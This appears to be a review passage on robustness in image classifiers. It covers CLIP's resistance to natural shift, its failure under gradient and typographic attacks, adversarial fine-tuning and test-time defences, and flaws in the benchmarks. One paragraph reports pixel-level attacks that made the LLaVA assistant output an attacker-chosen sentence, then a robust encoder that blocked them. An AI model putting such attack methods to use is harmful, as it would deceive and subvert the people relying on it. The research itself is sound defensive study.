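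### Hybrids of augmentation and attack

Some researchers combined the two approaches by letting an attacker choose the augmentation. AugMax, from Wang and colleagues, picks the AugMix operations at random and then searches for the most damaging way to blend them:

$$\max_{m,\,w} \; L\big(f(\tilde{x}(m, w)),\, y\big), \qquad 0\le m\le 1,\quad w_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The search takes five or ten gradient steps, and the network trains on both the clean picture and the worst blend, with a consistency loss. Because the blends vary so much, Wang and colleagues also added a normalisation layer. On CIFAR-10-C, a ResNeXt-29 trained this way reached 92.1% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for AugMix and 71.7% for ordinary training. On ImageNet-C, the improvement over AugMix was only 0.4 points. Some of the gain comes from the normalisation layer, which improved AugMix too.

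AugMax's attacker is much weaker than PGD's. With three chains, it controls three independent numbers, while PGD controls all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture. We shouldn't expect AugMax to protect against changes to individual pixels, then, and Wang and colleagues' main experiments don't test whether it does. AugMax scored 63.2% against the worst of ten random rotations and shifts, compared with 54.3% for AugMix and 30.3% for ordinary training. It scored 90.6% on CIFAR-10.1, the new natural test set, while the other two both scored 88.9%. That set has only about 2,000 pictures, so the difference of 1.7 points is weak evidence at best.

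Simply adding PGD adversarial examples to AugMix training lowers accuracy on corrupted images. On CIFAR-100-C, Wang and colleagues measured accuracies of 62.7% for AugMix, 47.7% for adversarial training and 51.4% for the two combined. The combination was also more than 16 points less accurate than AugMix alone on clean images.

Calian and colleagues gave their attacker more freedom. Their method, AdversarialAugment, takes an image-to-image network like DeepAugment's and searches for the small change to its weights that most increases the classifier's loss. If $c_\phi$ is the image-to-image network and $\phi_i$ are the weights of its layer $i$, the search is

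$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),\, y\big), \qquad \|\delta_i\|_2 \le \nu\,\|\phi_i\|_2 \text{ for every layer } i.$$

A limit $\nu$ of 0.015 allowed varied corruptions while keeping the object recognisable. The attacker never changes pixels directly, but some of the resulting images are close to what a pixel attack would produce.

Adding this to DeepAugment and AugMix on CIFAR-10 lowered the error on corrupted images only slightly, from 8.0% to 7.8%, but raised accuracy under attack at 2/255 from 23% to 50%. Standard accuracy fell by half a point. Robustness to attack can therefore change a lot while corruption robustness stays almost the same. The adversarially trained networks in the same study were still far more accurate under attack, at 78 to 80%.

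ImageNet was again harder. The most attack-resistant hybrid, which combined AdversarialAugment with DeepAugment, reached 43% accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5, compared with 18% for DeepAugment alone, but only 1.2% at an L-infinity budget of 2/255. A different combination, with four image-to-image networks, DeepAugment and AugMix, had the lowest corruption error in the study but only 0.15% accuracy at L-infinity 2/255.

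Adding DeepAugment and AugMix to AdversarialAugment also lowered accuracy on the new photographs in ImageNetV2, from 61.3% to 57.6%. Calian and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between robustness to corruptions and robustness to natural shift. But accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell by almost the same amount, from 73.2% to 69.3%, which is enough to explain the drop on ImageNetV2.

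## Do image-text models that resist natural shift withstand attacks?

CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021, does far better on several natural shifts than ordinary ImageNet models of the same accuracy. But an attacker who can see its gradients can reduce its accuracy to zero by changing each pixel by at most 2/255 of its range. Adversarial fine-tuning gives CLIP some resistance to attack and removes only part of its advantage on drawings and sketches. One model can therefore have both kinds of robustness, but resistance to natural shift does not produce resistance to attack.

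### How CLIP classifies from class names

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP on 400 million pictures from the internet, each paired with text that accompanied it. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which each turn their input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Image embeddings can be compared directly with text embeddings.

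1. Take a batch of $N$ = 32,768 pairs and compute the embedding of every picture and every text.
2. For picture $i$ and text $j$, compute the similarity $s_{ij}$, which is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, multiplied by a learned scale.
3. Adjust both encoders to raise the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lower that of the $N^2-N$ false ones, by minimising

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right].$$

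The first term rewards picking the right text for each picture, and the second rewards picking the right picture for each text.

To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a banana", and computes its embedding. CLIP then assigns a picture to the class whose text embedding is most similar to the picture's embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled ImageNet pictures.

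### The advantage on new pictures

Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on the seven natural shifts from the 204-model comparison: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet and the two video sets. An ordinary ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet. Every zero-shot CLIP model had much higher effective robustness than ordinary models, and the best reduced the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets by 75%.

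The table compares a ResNet-101 with one of the largest CLIP encoders, the vision transformer ViT-L/14. The ResNet figures come from *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024), and the CLIP figures come from *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025).

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 75.5% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 69.8% |
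| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 87.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 70.8% |

The two models are almost equally accurate on ImageNet, so the other rows are close to a direct comparison of effective robustness. The ImageNet-A row exaggerates the difference because that set is especially hard for ResNets. The gain on ImageNetV2 is the smallest, but it is still unusual. The formula of Recht and colleagues predicts 63.6% for a model with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy, and CLIP scores about six points higher, while the largest such gap in the 204-model comparison was 2.1 points.

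Some of CLIP's advantage comes from its flexible class names. YTBB-Robust, one of the two video sets, has a class "person" that ImageNet lacks. An ImageNet model therefore has to combine its predictions for a baseball player, a bridegroom and a scuba diver, while CLIP can use the word "person". Radford and colleagues found that writing class names for each test set raised average effective robustness by five points, mostly through large gains on a few sets.

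CLIP's developers suspected that zero-shot models do well because they can't learn patterns that hold only in ImageNet's training pictures. To test this, they kept CLIP's image encoder fixed and fitted a linear classifier to its embeddings of those pictures. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, but average accuracy on the seven shifts fell slightly. Accuracy improved on ImageNetV2 and barely changed on the two video sets. It fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. The fitted model's effective robustness was no better than that of the best earlier ImageNet models.

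Classifiers fitted to a few images per class had intermediate robustness. With 16 images per class, the classifier matched zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet but was less robust. Because the encoder never changed, this loss must come from how the final layer weighs the features. Radford and colleagues did not establish whether fine-tuning the whole model would also reduce robustness, or whether CLIP's original advantage came from its varied training data, the text or the absence of ImageNet training.

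### The same models under attack

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) attacked CLIP's ViT-L/14 encoder with the two gradient attacks from AutoAttack. With an L-infinity budget of 2/255, its accuracy fell from 74.9% to 0.0% on ImageNet, from 87.9% to 0.0% on ImageNet-R and from 59.6% to 0.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. The same encoder would look quite resistant to attack if judged by ImageNet-A, which *VITRIX-CLIPIN* lists as a test of "adversarial robustness" even though it involves no such attack.

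Even an attack with a perturbation budget of 1/255 can remove nearly all of a CLIP model's accuracy. In *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025) attacked a smaller CLIP model with ten steps of PGD. At that budget, accuracy fell from 59.7% to 1.2% on ImageNet, and from 61.5% to 2.7% on average over 16 datasets. At 4/255, the 16-dataset average fell to 0.1%.

The accuracy of ordinary ImageNet models also falls to about zero under attacks like these, so the figures don't show whether CLIP is better or worse than they are. Wang and colleagues compared CLIP with ordinary models of the same architecture, using 1,000 ImageNet pictures and an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Their white-box attacks use the model's own gradients, their transfer attacks compute the changes on a different model (an ordinary ResNet-152), and their black-box attacks estimate the gradient from the model's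 outputs alone. The table gives one attack of each kind and two natural shifts.

| Accuracy | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, CLIP | ViT-B/32, ordinary | ViT-B/32, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 59.9% | 78.7% | 63.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 35.1% | 60.5% | 44.7% | 69.3% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 22.2% | 35.5% | 32.6% | 42.4% |
| White-box attack | 0.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Transfer attack | 47.9% | 52.3% | 76.5% | 61.1% |
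| Black-box attack | 57.9% | 30.5% | 72.0% | 41.0% |

CLIP's lower ImageNet accuracy explains some of these differences but not the black-box result. Under the black-box attack, the ordinary ResNet-50 keeps 76% of its accuracy, while CLIP's ResNet-50 keeps 51%. The ordinary ViT-B/32 keeps 91%, and CLIP's ViT-B/32 keeps 65%. CLIP therefore seems easier to attack this way than an ordinary model.

The transfer results are mixed. CLIP's ViT-B/32 keeps about the same share of its accuracy as the ordinary ViT-B/32, while CLIP's ResNet-50 keeps considerably more than the ordinary ResNet-50. That advantage is probably not real resistance. The attacker computed the changes on a ResNet-152, which has a similar architecture to the ordinary ResNet-50 and the same training data, so the two are likely to share weaknesses that CLIP lacks.

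White-box attacks reduce accuracy to nearly zero, which leaves little to compare, but Wang and colleagues also measured the smallest change that fooled each model. With one attack, the median was about 1.2 steps out of 255 for the ordinary ViT-B/32 and 0.2 steps for CLIP's ViT-B/32. CLIP's lower accuracy on unaltered pictures may explain part of this gap, if the median includes pictures the model already misclassified and counts their required change as zero.

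Ordinary fine-tuning barely affects resistance to attack, though it changes accuracy on other data. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on Tiny ImageNet without any attacks. Accuracy on that dataset rose from 57.6% to 77.1%, and average accuracy on the 16 other datasets fell from 61.5% to 55.8%. Under attack at 1/255, average accuracy on those 16 rose only from 2.7% to 2.9%.

These results count against the broad version of the fragile-features argument, under which models far above the trend line should be harder to attack. One could object that CLIP's training data contains many drawings and paintings, so ImageNet-R isn't a shift for CLIP, and its features may be as fragile as ever. Wang and colleagues also suspect that some of the test pictures, or close copies, were in the training data. But if either explanation is right, a model can become accurate on new kinds of picture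 just by seeing more of them, without losing the weaknesses that attackers use.

CLIP's advantage doesn't extend to synthetic shifts either. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP was less accurate than ordinary models on ImageNet-C and on pictures repainted in artistic styles, and that its effective robustness on both was roughly the same as theirs.

### Words written in the picture

CLIP's training on text gives it another weakness. In a typographic attack, someone adds the name of a wrong class to the picture, and the model classifies the word instead of the object. The change is visible and isn't limited by an Lp budget, so typographic attacks belong in a separate category from the attacks above.

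Wang and colleagues measured this by printing a randomly chosen wrong class name in eight places on each ImageNet test picture. "Success" in the table means the model answered with the printed class.

| Model | Accuracy, ordinary | Success, ordinary | Accuracy, CLIP | Success, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 68.7% | 0.03% | 22.6% | 40.4% |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.0% | 0.02% | 45.1% | 13.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 80.1% | 0.02% | 45.6% | 25.1% |

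The ordinary models lose a few points of accuracy, presumably because the letters cover part of the object, but they almost never predict the printed class. On CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes and pictures so small that the words cover much of each one, the attack succeeded on 77 to 99% of pictures with CLIP and 2 to 8% with ordinary models.

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) traced the weakness to a small part of the network in OpenCLIP models, which are open versions of CLIP built on vision transformers. In these models, components called attention heads gather information from different parts of the picture and pass it to a summary that CLIP uses for classification. Hufe and colleagues ranked the heads by how much of their attention fell on printed text. They then switched off the heads' contributions to the summary one by one, keeping each change only if it helped against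 typographic attacks, and stopped before ordinary accuracy had fallen by a full percentage point.

Switching off at most a tenth of the attention heads raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 100 ImageNet classes by up to 22 points. The method also worked on photographs of real objects with words attached, raising one model's accuracy from 54.4% to 71.0%. Added text had lowered the accuracy of a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions by up to 22%, and the method recovered most of that loss.

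Hufe and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence. They argue that this isn't feasible because typographic attacks have no gradient to follow. But an attacker could try different words, fonts and positions, so the gains may be smaller against someone who knows about the defence.

### What adversarial fine-tuning costs

If resisting attacks and recognising new kinds of picture required incompatible features, making CLIP resistant to attacks should destroy its advantage under natural shift. Schlarmann and colleagues compared two ways of making it resistant, both fine-tuning only the image encoder $\phi$.

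TeCoA is ordinary adversarial training with the embeddings of ImageNet's class names as the classifier. Because this training uses only ImageNet's classes, it can distort the embeddings that CLIP needs for other classes.

FARE uses no labels. It trains the new encoder to give attacked pictures the embeddings that the original encoder $\phi_{\mathrm{orig}}$ gave the clean ones:

$$\min_\phi \sum_i \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \left\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{orig}}(x_i)\right\|_2^2.$$

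If this loss reached zero, no permitted attack could move the embedding, and clean pictures would keep their original embeddings exactly.

Schlarmann and colleagues ran each method for two passes over ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP. The column headings below give the perturbation budget used in fine-tuning. The average covers 13 datasets other than ImageNet, including ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

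| CLIP ViT-L/14 | Original | TeCoA, 2/255 | FARE, 2/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.9% | 80.2% | 74.2% | 75.2% | 70.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 87.9% | 80.1% | 85.5% | 74.3% | 80.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6% | 58.4% | 59.7% | 54.2% | 56.7% |
| Average of 13 datasets | 73.1% | 60.0% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 61.1% |
| ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | 0.0% | 37.3% | 16.6% | 44.3% | 33.3% |
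| ImageNet-R, attacked at 4/255 | 0.0% | 36.7% | 25.6% | 41.9% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet-Sketch, attacked at 4/255 | 0.0% | 32.8% | 22.5% | 34.2% | 30.9% |

TeCoA at 4/255 leaves ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged, so its losses of 13.6 points on ImageNet-R and 5.4 on ImageNet-Sketch are a fall in effective robustness. The attacks used in training may not have caused all of that fall, because TeCoA also trains on ImageNet labels, and fitting a linear classifier to those labels without any attacks had already lowered CLIP's accuracy on both sets.

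FARE gives a cleaner test because it doesn't use the labels. At 2/255, it lowers accuracy by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 2.4 on ImageNet-R, with no loss on ImageNet-Sketch. At 4/255, the losses are 4.5, 7.7 and 2.9 points. These are about what one would expect from a somewhat weaker CLIP model. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, an undefended CLIP ResNet with 70.7% accuracy on ImageNet scored 79.2% on ImageNet-R, slightly below FARE's 80.2%, and 50.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, well below FARE's 56.7%.

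All four fine-tuned models still score far higher than ordinary ImageNet models on renditions and sketches, so the two kinds of robustness conflict only mildly on these two sets. The comparison leaves out ImageNet-A and ImageNetV2, so it can't show whether the fine-tuned models also keep CLIP's advantage on unusual or newly collected photographs.

The resistance also carries over to new kinds of picture better than one might expect from the large losses in *OODRobustBench*. Under attack at 4/255, the TeCoA model trained at that budget keeps 59% of its accuracy on ImageNet, 56% on ImageNet-R and 63% on ImageNet-Sketch. The corresponding FARE model keeps 47%, 51% and 54%. ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, which may make its pictures harder to attack, but ImageNet-Sketch has the full 1,000.

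Accuracy falls more on specialised tasks. After fine-tuning at 4/255, accuracy at identifying car models falls from 77.9% to 37.9% for TeCoA and to 63.8% for FARE. On satellite images, it falls from 62.6% to about 20% for both.

Other experiments found a much larger loss of accuracy on ImageNet itself. In *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026), a CLIP model's accuracy fell from 67.4% to 52.4% with TeCoA and to 54.9% with FARE, even though the fine-tuning again used ImageNet. The good results for ViT-L/14 may therefore depend on the encoder or the training settings. Researchers are still looking for ways to preserve more of the original model's performance. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes methods that keep the new model's class probabilities close to the original's, or that fine-tune on image-text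 pairs from the web.

A resistant encoder can also protect a larger system. LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 assistant that answers questions about pictures, uses CLIP's ViT-L/14 unchanged. Schlarmann and colleagues found that attacks at 2/255 lowered its accuracy on one question-answering test from 74.5% to 2.9%. Attacks of the same size made it produce a sentence the researchers had chosen in all 150 attempts. When they swapped in the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, without retraining LLaVA, accuracy was 68.3% without an attack and 40.7% with one, and none of the 150 attempts succeeded. These results are only weak evidence about current assistants or newer image encoders such as SigLIP 2 and DINOv3, which are trained differently from CLIP.

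### Defences added at test time

Because fine-tuning lowers accuracy on many tasks, several groups in 2025 tried leaving CLIP unchanged and repairing each image or its embedding at test time. Most of the gains they reported are against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

Xing and colleagues noticed that a little random noise moves the embedding of an attacked picture less than that of a clean one. Their defence, test-time counterattack (TTC), adds noise to each incoming picture. If the embedding hardly moves, TTC runs a PGD-style search for a change to the picture that moves the embedding as far as possible, to try to undo the attack. Against attacks of strength 1/255, TTC raised average accuracy over the 16 datasets from 2.7% to 39.2%. At 4/255, it reached 20.6%, but this required a stronger counterattack, which cut accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures from 59.7% to 34.0%.

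*ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) flips and rotates each picture and measures how the embedding changes. If it shifts in a similar direction for all the copies, the method treats the picture as attacked and corrects the embedding along that direction. Average accuracy over 13 datasets was 80.9% under attacks of size 4/255, compared with 60.2% on clean pictures.

A defended model should not be more accurate under attack than it is without an attack. Su and Balogh explain that a standard attack pushes the embedding directly away from the correct class, so the direction of the push reveals that class. When they raised the attack budget to 127.5/255, enough to ruin any picture, the accuracy of the ATAC defence went up. When the attacker targeted a particular wrong class instead, ATAC's average accuracy on six datasets was only 35.4%.

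They then tested attackers who know how each defence works. Averages over another set of six datasets, at 4/255, were:

| Defence | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker who adapts to it |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| ATAC | 76.7% | 7.2% |

Neither defence withstood attack. Against an attacker who adapts, ATAC is about as accurate as TeCoA fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, which averages 6.8% on the same six datasets. ATAC is still more accurate on clean images, averaging 57% compared with 33% for TeCoA.

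This makes other results from the same period hard to interpret. *R-TPT* (2025), which adjusts the text prompts for each picture, reports 47.7% accuracy on attacked ImageNet pictures for a CLIP ResNet-50 that scores 0.1% without it. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports 24.6% on ImageNet at 4/255, with clean accuracy falling from 59.7% to 41.9%. According to *Beyond False Stability* (2026), the usual test for such defences computes the attack on plain CLIP and then switches the defence on. Accuracy in that test is an upper bound on accuracy against attacks that take the defence into account, and the adaptive results for TTC and ATAC suggest that the gap between the two can be very large.

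Stronger attacks weaken test-time defences even when the attacker doesn't adapt to them. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) found that TTC gave only limited protection against PGD with 100 steps, where Xing and colleagues had used ten. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) likewise found that existing test-time defences deteriorate sharply as attacks get stronger. It proposes adjusting the correction to each picture, and reports large gains on attacked pictures from ImageNet and its shifted variants, with little loss of clean accuracy.

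## Is the separation a product of how robustness is measured?

CLIP is robust to natural shift, but its accuracy collapses under adversarial attack, which makes it one of the clearest examples of the separation. However, CLIP may have trained on images much like those in the tests, and the usual baseline for effective robustness comes from models with different training data. Critics have also found faults in the test sets, and some researchers call a test "adversarial" even when it involves no search for a model's errors. These objections weaken the evidence from CLIP more than the evidence from adversarially trained models.

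### Did CLIP train on the test pictures?

In a 2024 comparison of CLIP with ordinary models, Wang and colleagues checked whether CLIP's training data overlapped with the test sets. OpenAI has not released that data, so they used YFCC100M, a public collection of pictures that they treat as a subset of it. They computed embeddings with one of CLIP's encoders and discarded every test picture whose embedding was too similar to that of a YFCC100M picture. Removing these pictures lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNetV2 and raised it on Stylized ImageNet, a synthetic set. The researchers concluded that overlap could explain at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shift.

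This is suggestive, but it has another possible explanation. Test pictures with a close match in a huge photo collection probably show their objects in a typical way, which makes them easier for any model. Removing them could lower accuracy even for a model that had never seen the matches.

Removing pictures from the training set and retraining is a better test. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues did this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), using LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web. They found that LAION-400M contains near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch pictures, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION was 35% accurate on sketches with no close match in its training data and up to 69% accurate on duplicated ones.

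They then made LAION as unlike each test set as ImageNet is:

1. For each test picture, find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and record the similarity.
2. Delete every LAION picture that is more similar to the test picture than that.
3. Train a new CLIP model on what is left.

Accuracy fell on some test sets, but overall it stayed high. Near-copies of the test pictures therefore can't explain most of CLIP's performance.

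But deleting near-copies of particular sketches still leaves millions of other drawings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled 19,000 LAION pictures by hand and trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions. They found that renditions made up at least 6.4% of one of the earlier pruned training sets, or about 12 million pictures, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet's training set, or about 5,000 pictures.

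They also assembled a training set of 57 million web images, all photographs. CLIP models trained on it did much worse on renditions, and the researchers concluded that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of generalising to new domains. That may be too strong, since they also found that training on one domain helps somewhat with the other. The two studies are consistent, because CLIP benefits greatly from training on sketches but doesn't need to have seen the ones in the test set.

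CLIP is therefore a poor example of a model that handles unfamiliar kinds of picture well, at least for drawings. The evidence from adversarially trained ImageNet models doesn't have this problem. Most of them were never trained on web collections. Exposure to the test pictures also couldn't explain why their effective robustness on new photographs was surprisingly close to zero, because it would have raised their scores on natural shifts.

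### Distortions that are new even to web-trained models

The web also contains plenty of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so ImageNet-C may no longer be a shift for models trained on web images. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) replaces its distortions with six that are too artificial to be common online. Three of them rebuild a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, redraw it in bent vertical lines, or displace strips of it like a digital glitch. The other three cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with stickers, or change its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion has five strengths, and the task has only 16 broad classes so that people can take the same test.

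To check that its distortions were new, LAION-C measured how far the distribution of its image embeddings lies from LAION's. The distance was about 70 for LAION-C and 40 for ImageNet-C. A more destructive distortion would probably also increase this distance, so it doesn't measure novelty alone.

A fine-tuning experiment shows how much a model's accuracy on distorted pictures depends on whether it has trained on similar ones. A large vision transformer, pre-trained on two billion LAION pictures and fine-tuned on ImageNet, classified 99.8% of the undistorted pictures correctly. Its accuracy on the six distortions ranged from 24.6% (stickers) to 88.2% (checkerboard) and averaged 57%. After training on pictures with the same kinds of distortion, it averaged 88%. Training recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the distorted pictures must still have contained much of the information needed to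 recognise the objects.

Some web-trained models have evidently also become better at handling distortions that are unlikely to have been in their training data. On most of the distortions in LAION-C, the best of the 58 models that Li and colleagues tested matched or beat the best of 19 human participants, though people still did better on the strongest vertical lines. But LAION-C applies the same distortions to every model, so even a perfect score would not be evidence that a model can resist an attacker who searches for its particular errors.

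### A fairer baseline for models with different training data

The ordinary models that set the baseline for effective robustness have an advantage on the ImageNet test because they trained on pictures from the same source. A web-trained model lacks that advantage, so its ImageNet accuracy may understate how good it is in general. The baseline would then predict too low an accuracy for it on shifted pictures.

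Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, showed that the choice of standard test can reverse the conclusion about which models are more robust. They compared ImageNet models with CLIP models trained on 15 million YFCC pictures, using ImageNetV2 as the shifted test. The YFCC models were mostly above the line for ImageNet models when ImageNet was the standard test, but the ImageNet models were mostly above the line for YFCC models when the standard test was drawn from YFCC. Each group looked robust when the standard test came from the other group's training data.

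Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from two standard tests at once, one for each source of training data. If $x$ and $y$ are the accuracies on the two tests, the prediction is

$$\mathrm{logit}(\beta(x,y)) = w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b.$$

This replaces the line with a plane and leaves the rest of the definition unchanged.

Suppose both weights are 0.5 and $b$ is −0.3. An ImageNet model scores 75% on ImageNet and 55% on a web test, and a web-trained model scores 60% and 70%. The plane predicts 58.7% for the first and 58.1% for the second. If both models match these predictions, neither has any effective robustness. Someone who looked only at ImageNet accuracy would see the second model almost match the first on shifted pictures despite scoring 15 points lower on ImageNet.

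To fit the plane, Shi and colleagues trained models on ImageNet, web data and mixtures of the two. They made the web test sets by matching captions to ImageNet class names. For models trained at least partly on LAION, the fit explained 22% of the variation in ImageNet-R accuracy with one standard test and 98% with two.

They then applied the plane to downloaded OpenCLIP models, which were trained on LAION and had not been used to fit the plane. The table gives the models' effective robustness in percentage points.

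| Shifted test | Baseline from ImageNet accuracy only | Baseline from ImageNet and LAION accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | +4.7 | +0.4 |
| ImageNet-R | +39.8 | +7.5 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | +38.9 | −1.3 |
| ObjectNet | +6.9 | −1.4 |
| Average | +22.6 | +1.3 |

Only about 6% of the average advantage remains, nearly all of it from renditions. For the smaller LAION models they trained themselves, the average advantage fell from 6.0 points to zero, and for the YFCC models it fell from 2.6 to 0.8. They concluded that zero-shot CLIP models have no better effective robustness than ordinary classifiers.

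Whether to accept this depends on what effective robustness is for. LAION contains many drawings, so a test set taken from it probably does too. Adjusting for accuracy on that test set then removes from the comparison some of the skill that ImageNet-Sketch measures. Someone who needs to classify sketches will still do far better with CLIP, regardless of what the plane predicts. The ImageNetV2 result is harder to explain this way, because ImageNetV2 consists of ordinary photographs and the advantage almost vanished there too.

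The method also requires knowing what data every model was trained on, so it can't be applied directly to OpenAI's CLIP. The OpenCLIP models have to serve as substitutes.

If the two-test baseline is right, CLIP has little of either kind of robustness, so its failure under attack can't show that a model can be robust to natural shift without resisting attacks. The same doubt applies to the gains that Taori and colleagues found in models trained on extra data.

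The ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix is a better example. It was trained on altered ImageNet images, so the ordinary ImageNet baseline suits it. It gained about ten points of effective robustness on renditions but still had almost no robustness to attacks of ordinary size. The ordinary baseline also suits the adversarially trained ImageNet models. Shi and colleagues don't intend their method to replace this baseline for models that share a training set.

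### Selection bias in ImageNetV2

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the 11 to 14 point accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 to how the dataset's makers matched the new images to the old ones.

Recht and colleagues had matched the two sets on selection frequency, the share of crowd workers who agree that a picture shows its labelled class. Pictures with a high selection frequency are easier for models too. But only about ten workers rated each picture, so every measurement was noisy. If a Flickr candidate and an ImageNet picture both had a measured selection frequency of 75%, the candidate's true frequency was probably lower. ImageNet's pictures had already passed a quality filter, while the Flickr candidates were mostly worse, so the candidate's measurement was more likely to be too high by chance.

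In a simplified model, the true selection frequencies follow a Beta$(\alpha+1,\beta)$ distribution for ImageNet and Beta$(\alpha,\beta)$ for the candidates. If $n$ workers rate each picture, the matched set has the distribution

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\mathrm{ImageNet}} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{\mathrm{Flickr}}.$$

With $\alpha=\beta=2$ and ten workers, 29% of the mixture still has the distribution of the unmatched candidates. With 40 workers, it would be 9%.

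Engstrom and colleagues then collected new ratings from 40 workers per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, whereas ImageNetV2 had been slightly higher in the original measurements. They also found the bias in the original data. When they repeated the matching with five workers per picture instead of ten, the accuracy gap grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise was the cause.

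Reweighting ImageNetV2 by the new ratings reduced the average gap from 11.7 to 5.7 points. The new ratings are noisy too, and two ways of correcting for that noise gave gaps of 4.6 and 3.6 points. The researchers prefer the last estimate, 3.6 ± 1.5 points. It depends on the statistical model they fitted, but they suspect that differences between workers hide further bias, which would make the true gap even smaller.

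The correction changes comparisons between models less than it changes the size of the drop. All models are tested on the same images, and corrected accuracy on ImageNetV2 still rises linearly with ImageNet accuracy. But the slope falls from 1.13 to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09, so the earlier finding that better models lose less accuracy on ImageNetV2 may largely result from the bias.

ImageNetV2 leaves little room for adversarially trained models to show a benefit. If all but 3.6 points of the drop come from harder pictures, a model that eliminated the rest would gain only a few times the test's sampling error of about one point. An effective robustness near zero on ImageNetV2 is therefore weaker evidence of separation than it first appears, and the case depends more on ObjectNet, where accuracy falls much further. Large adversarially trained networks were close to the line there too,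 although ordinary models scatter more widely around it.

Other test sets also have faults. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues found that at least 5% of the images in ImageNet-R should be classed as photographs, not renditions. An error of that size could shift effective robustness a little but could hardly produce gains of 20 points.

### "Attacks" that do not search for errors

Zimmerli found that attack success falls by 3.2 points with ten times the data and by 13.4 points with ten times the model size. The "attacks" are ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and changes such as geometric masks and random shifts of colour, so these results are not good evidence that scale helps models resist adversarial examples.

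Attack success here is the share of correctly classified pictures that a model gets wrong after the change. Where a set has no unaltered originals, as with the paintings and toys in ImageNet-R, Zimmerli substitutes the relative drop in accuracy from a similar clean set:

$$\frac{\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}-\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{shifted}}}{\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{clean}}}.$$

That is a measure of natural shift under another name.

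Even the scaling with data is uncertain. Larger models usually train on more data (the correlation in this collection is 0.59). When Zimmerli fitted both together, the effect of ten times as much data shrank to 0.46 points, while the effect of model size stayed at 12.5.

The results can't show how worst-case robustness scales, because none of these tests involves searching for the change that a particular model handles worst. If an attacker can choose among 1,000 changes, each of which independently fools the model with probability $p$, the attacker succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^{1000}$. Reducing $p$ from 10% to 1% makes the model fail a tenth as often under a random change, but the attacker still succeeds more than 99.99% of the time. Real changes aren't independent, but average and worst-case robustness can still improve at very different rates.

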